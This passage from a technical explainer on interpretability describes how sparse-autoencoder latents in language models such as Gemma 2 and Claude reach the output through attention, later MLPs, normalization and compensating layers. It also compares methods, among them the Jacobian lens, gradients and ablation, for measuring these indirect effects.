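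Ablations support the link between the weights and real attention. Liu and Deng removed query specialists at a position in the texts that activate them most, then measured how much the attention at that position changed in the head identified from the weights. The median KL divergence was between 0.010 and 0.246, depending on the model and layer. For a head that splits its attention evenly between two positions, these values correspond to shifts to about 57–43 and 81–19. Removing, at the same position, a latent that met neither criterion gave values between 0.00004 and 0.0017.

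Removing a key hub changed the average attention from later positions by only 0.01 to 0.29 percentage points. This average covers a median of 50 to 80 positions, so a change of 0.2 points could come from a 12-point change at one position out of 60 and no change at the others. The change was typically 9 to 37 times as large as for the comparison latent.

Liu and Deng matched the pairs in this comparison by the length of the decoder vector rather than by activation, which is the same weakness as in the ablations of token-coherent latents. For key hubs, they also ignored the sign of the change, although the weights predict a decrease. They measured attention, so the results don't show how much of a latent's effect on the logits occurs this way. Their method covers only the next layer, but a head many layers later can read the same decoder vector.

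Their method also omits the value and output matrices, which carry a latent's content between positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined these matrices in Anthropic's Claude models. Decoder vectors that the Jacobian lens associates with a few tokens matched the value and output matrices of nearby heads much more strongly than other decoder vectors did. Their match with the query and key matrices was weaker, though still above chance. So attention may mainly copy the content of these latents, and a latent that does not qualify as a specialist can still affect later text.

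Within a single pass through the network, only attention carries information between positions, and a latent's effect can appear long after it fires. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" to Claude Sonnet 4.5's residual stream during a user message saying that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. The model didn't write "lightning" at the start of its reply, but it named the word later, when it reported the thought. Switching off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best relay such directions cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. The directions came from the Jacobian lens, not an autoencoder, but the same heads would relay a latent's decoder vector.

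The meaning of some latents seems to depend on the surrounding text. Sun and colleagues describe two latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with nearly opposite decoder vectors. In one text, one fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, they fired on healthcare and a press conference. When the researchers steered with latents from such pairs, the continuations often moved towards whatever each latent had marked in that text.

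A language model judged which of a pair's two latents each continuation fitted better. For the 11 pairs that steered best, it rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A decoder vector's direct effect favours the same tokens in every text, so it can't easily explain this difference. Later layers probably look up what the text has associated with the direction. Sun and colleagues caution that the latents might instead represent some general property too abstract to name.

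### Later MLPs and later latents

A neuron in a later MLP multiplies the stream by its input weights, so a decoder vector that resembles those weights can switch the neuron on or off. The neuron then writes its own vector, which may favour tokens that are not on the latent's list. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the latent's list began with "cat", but its main effect was on "war" because of a single neuron.

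Some latents cause a much larger response in the next layer's MLP than others. Gurnee and colleagues passed individual directions through that MLP and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens's token directions produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did. The researchers then sorted a dictionary's decoder vectors by how sharply each one's lens scores peak on a few tokens. The vectors with the sharpest peaks caused the largest responses, while those in the bottom half caused responses little larger than random directions did. However, the test feeds in each direction alone, and in real text a neuron's response also depends on everything else in the residual stream.

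Researchers can trace such effects from latent to latent if they have dictionaries for several layers. Let $\mathbf{e}_j$ be the encoder vector of a later latent and $J_{\ell\to m}$ the Jacobian from the earlier latent's layer to the later one's, computed on a particular text. The earlier latent then contributes approximately

$$\Delta f_j \approx f_i\;\mathbf{e}_j\cdot J_{\ell\to m}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

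to the later one's activation. Multiplying this by the later latent's own effect on a logit gives the effect of the whole path. For example, an early latent with an activation of 10 might add 0.6 to a later latent for every unit of its own activation, and the later latent might add 0.5 to a token's logit per unit. The path adds 3 to the logit. If the early latent's direct contribution to that token is only 0.02 per unit, or 0.2 in total, the token may not appear on its list at all.

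In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits of latents. They compared pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as a singular and a plural verb, and used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to the difference in output. In these circuits, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and later ones promote the matching verb form. The estimates were least reliable in the earliest layers, where the network's response is far from linear.

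*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which are built by replacing the model's MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so one latent's effect on the next no longer passes through ordinary neurons. The method also holds the attention patterns and normalization scales at their values for the prompt. The connections between latents are then linear, so the contributions to each latent add up.

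One attribution graph shows how a Claude model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to activate others that promote "Austin". Replacing the Texas latents with ones for California made the model answer "Sacramento". The top tokens promoted by a Texas latent's decoder vector would probably be words for Texas, but the latent's main effect in this sentence is on the name of a city, and that effect depends on the word "capital" elsewhere in the text.

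Gurnee and colleagues found that directions not taken from a sparse autoencoder can also affect the output through later layers. Claude answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. When they replaced the Tchaikovsky direction with the Beethoven direction in the middle layers, the answer became "German", although neither direction represents a nationality.

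Attribution graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they can show what a head copies but not why it attended to one position rather than another. They therefore leave out the changes in queries and keys that Liu and Deng measured. Each graph also describes only a single prompt.

### Latents that act through normalization

A latent can affect the output without favouring any token if it writes in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Its vocabulary projection is then almost flat, but it increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization shrinks every logit.

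Suppose the final stream has a length of 100 and the latent adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to it. The length becomes 125, and every logit falls to 80% of its previous value. If one token led another by 3, it now leads by 2.4, so it goes from about 20 times as likely as the other token to about 11 times. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities are spread more evenly.

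Sun and colleagues found evidence of this mechanism in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, among the latents whose encoder vectors lie partly along these directions. These latents make up 40% of the layer's dense latents (those that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens). The texts that activate them are as hard to interpret as their token lists.

Removing the decoder direction of a single such latent from the residual stream can change the entropy of the next-token probabilities. For some of these latents, especially latent 14325, the change was much larger than for 50 randomly chosen latents. Latents 14325 and 13748, which point in opposite directions, form a pair whose activation closely tracks the entropy of the model's output.

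Removing this pair's direction lowered the entropy, as expected if the pair normally increases the norm of the residual stream and so flattens the output probabilities. Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation with the normalization scale fixed at its original value, and the effect became much smaller, so most of the effect passed through the normalization.

Some latents in this group don't work this way, since removing them barely changed the entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that these may track other internal signals, such as attention sinks, which are positions that attract a lot of attention whatever their content. A sink signal would reach the output through attention keys rather than normalization.

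The experiment is limited as evidence about token lists because the researchers selected the latents by their encoder vectors, while the vocabulary projection uses the decoder vectors, and the two can differ. They also removed the direction at every position, including where the latent doesn't fire, so the entropy changes don't measure the effect of switching off the latent.

Sun and colleagues found that most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors, so the tokens one promotes are roughly the tokens the other suppresses. For these latents, a dashboard's list of suppressed tokens is no more or less meaningful than its list of promoted tokens.

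Normalization can also produce indirect effects well before the final layer, because each attention layer and MLP in Gemma 2 normalizes its input. When a latent adds a large vector to the residual stream, everything else in the stream becomes relatively smaller in the normalized inputs to later layers. A middle-layer latent could therefore weaken another latent's influence through normalization alone.

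### Compensation by later layers

So far the projection has mostly understated a latent's effect, but it can also overstate it, because later layers sometimes compensate when an experiment removes a component. Suppose a latent directly adds 3 to the logit of " freezer", and a later MLP lowers the logit of whichever token leads by 1.5. Without the latent, " freezer" no longer leads, so the MLP stops lowering its logit. If changes in the normalization add back another 0.3, the logit falls by only 1.2. The projection correctly gives the direct effect of 3, which is 2.5 times the total effect.

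*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, another layer often compensated, and that late MLPs tended to reduce the probability of the most likely token. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and might have explained the redundancy.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual attention heads from several model families. When a head was ablated, later components usually restored part of its direct effect, but the amount varied a lot from text to text and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of the repair to the final normalization and part to small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head.

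Both studies removed whole layers or heads, which contribute much more to the residual stream than one latent does, so the size of the repair may differ for a latent. Cho and colleagues' experiments give less direct evidence on latents. The target token often kept its rank after they removed a single-word latent, but tied embeddings may explain much of the difference between models.

A newer experiment shows that later layers can rebuild content in another form. Gurnee and colleagues split a model's vector for a concept, such as a particular sport, into the part that a few Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

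Even this small effect passed through the lens directions. When the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original strength in every layer, the 5% fell to zero, so later layers had evidently converted the rest of the vector into the form the model reports from. Similarly, removing a latent in one layer may leave enough related content for later layers to write it back. One way to detect this is to remove the same direction over a range of layers, although this also prevents those layers from using the direction for other purposes.

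### Ways to include the missing routes

Four methods include at least some of the indirect effects.

| Method | Cost | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian averaged over texts | Many backward passes, once per model, then one matrix product per dictionary | Opposite effects in different texts cancel; early layers give noise |
| Gradient on one text | One forward and one backward pass for all latents | Misjudges neurons and heads that are fully on or off |
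| Ablation | One run per latent and text | Includes compensation; doesn't show the route |
| Amplifying the latent and reading the output | One run per latent, strength and text | Activations far above normal, often where the latent would be off |

The Jacobian lens is the most direct replacement for the vocabulary projection, because it also gives one list of tokens per latent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it to the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders and calculates the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of each latent's token scores. One latent fires on numerical limits, in phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1". Its excess kurtosis is 20.9, higher than that of 99.9% of the latents in its dictionary, and its top tokens are forms of "limit" in several languages.

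The corrected list describes this latent's subject, but the model isn't about to write "limit" when the latent fires. Because the lens also counts effects on later positions, a high score can mean that the latent makes a word available for later use. The researchers therefore separated out latents that predict the next word, defined as those whose top ten lens tokens included the actual next token in more than 10% of their strongest activations. With these latents excluded, the share of latents with sharply peaked lens scores reached about 15% in the best layers.

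Most latents still had no useful list. A latent for the loop variable in a countdown loop had an excess kurtosis of only 0.3, and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation had 0.5. Their top lens tokens were unrelated to what activates them. Correcting for the later layers doesn't fix every noisy list, because many latents have a function that no single word describes.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on prompts whose answers require a known intermediate step, such as a question where the model must get to "Mars" before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens identified the intermediate word more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts, with a small advantage on two sets and a substantial one on the other four. On questions with several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the model's predictions about twice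 as much as removing the logit lens's direction.

The Jacobian lens did worse at predicting the model's next token, though, trailing the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. The researchers consider this an advantage because they want to see intermediate steps rather than the final answer. But the Jacobian lens would be worse in many layers for someone who reads a token list as a prediction of the next word. The variant of the lens that counts only effects on the current position is closer to what the vocabulary projection is supposed to measure.

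Another variant holds attention patterns fixed while computing the Jacobian, so it includes what heads copy but not changes in where they attend. It performed about as well as the default, and its directions sometimes had larger effects on the output. This is weak evidence that changes in queries and keys matter less on average than copied content, but it may not apply to a latent whose main role is to redirect one head.

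Correcting the token lists takes little data. The lens already beat the logit lens after averaging over 10 prompts of 128 tokens, and using 1,000 prompts improved it only modestly. It performs worst in roughly the first third of the layers, where its readings are as noisy as the logit lens's and the token lists most need correcting. The researchers leave open whether those layers contain nothing the lens should detect or whether the lens misses what is there.

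The tuned lens doesn't solve this problem either. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the layers, its learned matrix was almost the identity and its better predictions came from its offset alone. The offset isn't applied when translating a single latent's decoder vector, so translating one from an early layer with this tuned lens would give nearly the same token list as no translation.

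The lens has a different problem with words that the tokenizer splits. In one of the paper's examples, it gives "black" where the intended concept is "blackmail". To fix this, the researchers built a separate direction for each of about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's activations just before it would write the word. This takes a few hundred runs per word, and it brings back some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the final answer.

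Gradients on a single text avoid averaging over contexts, and one backward pass estimates the effect of every latent. These estimates fail when a component is near its limit. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and one gets 99.3% because its score is 5 higher. If a latent supplies 6 of that difference, removing it would cut the share to 27%. The gradient estimate is a fall of only 4 percentage points, because small changes in score barely affect a share that is already close to 100%. Averaging the gradient over several values of the latent's activation between zero and its actual value corrects much of this error, but takes a few more passes.

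Ablation measures a latent's true total effect on the chosen text, including any compensation by later layers, but it needs a separate run for each latent. The Gemma 2 dictionary with the "dashboard" latent has about 121 active latents per token, so testing each of them at every position in a 128-token passage would take more than 15,000 runs. If two latents do the same job, each can look unimportant when ablated alone because the other is still active.

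TokenChange includes a latent's effects through every route to the output and needs no backward passes. But like steering, it uses latent activations at which a neuron or head may respond quite differently than it does in ordinary text, so the resulting list can include tokens that the latent never promotes at its usual strength.

### The direct share by layer

The most useful number for someone reading a dashboard would be the fraction of a latent's total effect that the projection describes, layer by layer. For a target token $t$ on a given text, it is

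$$\text{direct share} = \frac{(f_i/\sigma)\;\mathbf{w}_t\cdot\Gamma\,\mathbf{d}_i}{o_t - o_t^{\text{ablated}}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the final normalization scale in the original run and $o_t^{\text{ablated}}$ is the token's logit after removing the latent. In the " freezer" example the share is 3 divided by 1.2, or 250%. A share near 100% means that the later layers change little, a share near zero means that almost all of the effect is indirect, and a negative share means that the latent's real effect is the opposite of what its token list suggests.

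Liu and Deng measured the total effect on the output of ablating token-coherent latents, but the direct share of that effect can't be calculated from their published medians. The medians are of absolute values, and the calculation would also require each latent's activation and the final normalization scale on each text. Their attention ablations recorded changes in attention rather than in the output, so they don't give the share either.

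Comparing two lenses gives a rough idea of how the share of a latent's effect that passes through later layers might change with depth. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the Jacobian lens's and the logit lens's directions for each token in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The similarity was close to zero in the first third of the network, climbed to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the way through, and approached 1 in the last few layers.

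At a cosine similarity of 0.7, only about half of a direction's squared length is shared, so two decoder vectors with the same vocabulary projection could still have quite different total effects. The comparison also includes effects on later positions, averages over texts, and comes from a much larger model than most studies of token lists use. Ablating a latent on a few dozen ordinary texts, and recording its activation and the final normalization scale each time, would show how much of its effect passes through later layers.
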